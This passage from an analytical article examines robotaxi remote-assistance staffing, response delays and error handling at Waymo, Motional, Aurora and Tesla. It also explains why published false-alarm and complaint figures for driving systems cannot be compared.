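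Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* reports that about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The fleet drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about one worker per 43 vehicles, and one hour of a worker's time for about every 340 miles or 34 rides.

Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* takes this as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without asking. The figure does rule out constant supervision by one person per car. It doesn't show that requests are rare, because a request may take only seconds:

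| Requests each person answers per hour | Miles per request | Rides per request |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 12 (the control-room target) | 28 | 3 |
| 1 | 340 | 34 |
| 0.1 | 3,400 | 340 |

All four rows are consistent with Waymo's staffing. A company also needs spare staff for times when many cars need help at once, such as during a storm or power cut, so the average worker may be idle for much of a shift.

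### What happens after the call

Senator Markey also asked how long a vehicle waits before a person begins to help. His report mostly gives the one-way network delay instead, which averages between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds for the companies that disclosed it. Waymo's delay is 0.15 seconds for staff in the United States and 0.25 seconds for staff abroad. Research cited in the report suggests that a delay of 0.3 seconds can be dangerous when a person is driving the vehicle remotely. Tesla allows its staff to drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, and at that speed the car travels 1.3 metres in 0.3 seconds.

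Network delay matters less for a vehicle that has already stopped to request help. Motional writes that its vehicles are usually stationary or moving very slowly during these interactions. If one is blocking a lane, whether the video arrives in 0.15 or 0.25 seconds matters far less than whether somebody looks at it within five seconds or five minutes. Motional measures how long its staff take to connect and resolve a request, but its letter doesn't give the results.

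Some companies have planned for calls for help that go unanswered or don't solve the problem. Aurora's trucks are designed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody responds. Motional's vehicles stay stopped if remote staff can't solve the problem, and the company may send someone to the scene. Waymo told Congress that some of its American staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a travel lane at 2 mph, although Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that by February they had done so only in training.

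Remote staff can also give the wrong answer. Senator Edward J. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from remote staff and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, although all seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. One incident isn't enough to calculate an error rate. A company that wants to count both kinds of error should record wrong answers as well as unneeded questions.

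### Why the published numbers cannot be ranked

Each measure has its own denominator, and each can change without any change in how well a vehicle recognises danger:

| Measure | What it counts | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints per vehicle | Events that annoyed or frightened someone enough to report them | Publicity, and how easy it is to complain |
| False activations per mile | Braking that a reviewer judges unnecessary | The roads, and the reviewer's standard |
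| Stops per mile | Every halt the software chooses for safety | Whether the vehicle can slow down instead |
| Requests per mile or ride | Questions that reach a person | Whether the software first tries to solve the problem |
| Vehicles per staff member | Staffing | The length of requests, and spare capacity |

Even a single machine's false-alarm rate depends on which response is counted. With the two-stage response described earlier, the delivery robot slows down for 72 false events a shift but makes only 0.72 false calls for help. Its makers could advertise the low call rate even though pedestrians stuck behind the robot would notice the slowdowns. To let others judge both, they would have to publish the number of slowdowns, full stops and calls per kilometre, how long each lasted, and how many had a real cause. They would also need to report the dangers that caused no alarm.

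The table below gathers the published figures. The per-vehicle rates are calculated from the totals in each source.

| System | Figure | Unit | Source | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla cruise control and driving features, 2021–2022 models | 1 per 588 cars | Complaints to the regulator by June 2026 | NHTSA | Closed without a recall |
| The same Teslas | 1 per 27 cars | Reports to the regulator or Tesla, without duplicates | NHTSA | Closed without a recall |
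| Freightliner emergency braking | 18 | Complaints | Land Line | Investigation open since May 2023 |
| New US cars and light trucks under FMVSS 127 | Less than 0.25 g | Extra braking allowed in two track tests | eCFR | Compulsory from September 2029 unless NHTSA adopts the delay |
| Waymo taxis | 1 per 43 cars | Remote staff on duty | Waymo | Waymo defended its practices to Congress |
| Motional taxis | About 6%, down from 90% in 2022 | Share of remote interactions about unusual static obstacles | Motional's letter | Motional credits better avoidance |
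| Vehicles of all seven companies | Not disclosed | Remote assistance sessions per mile or trip | Office of Senator Edward J. Markey | Senator called for federal oversight |
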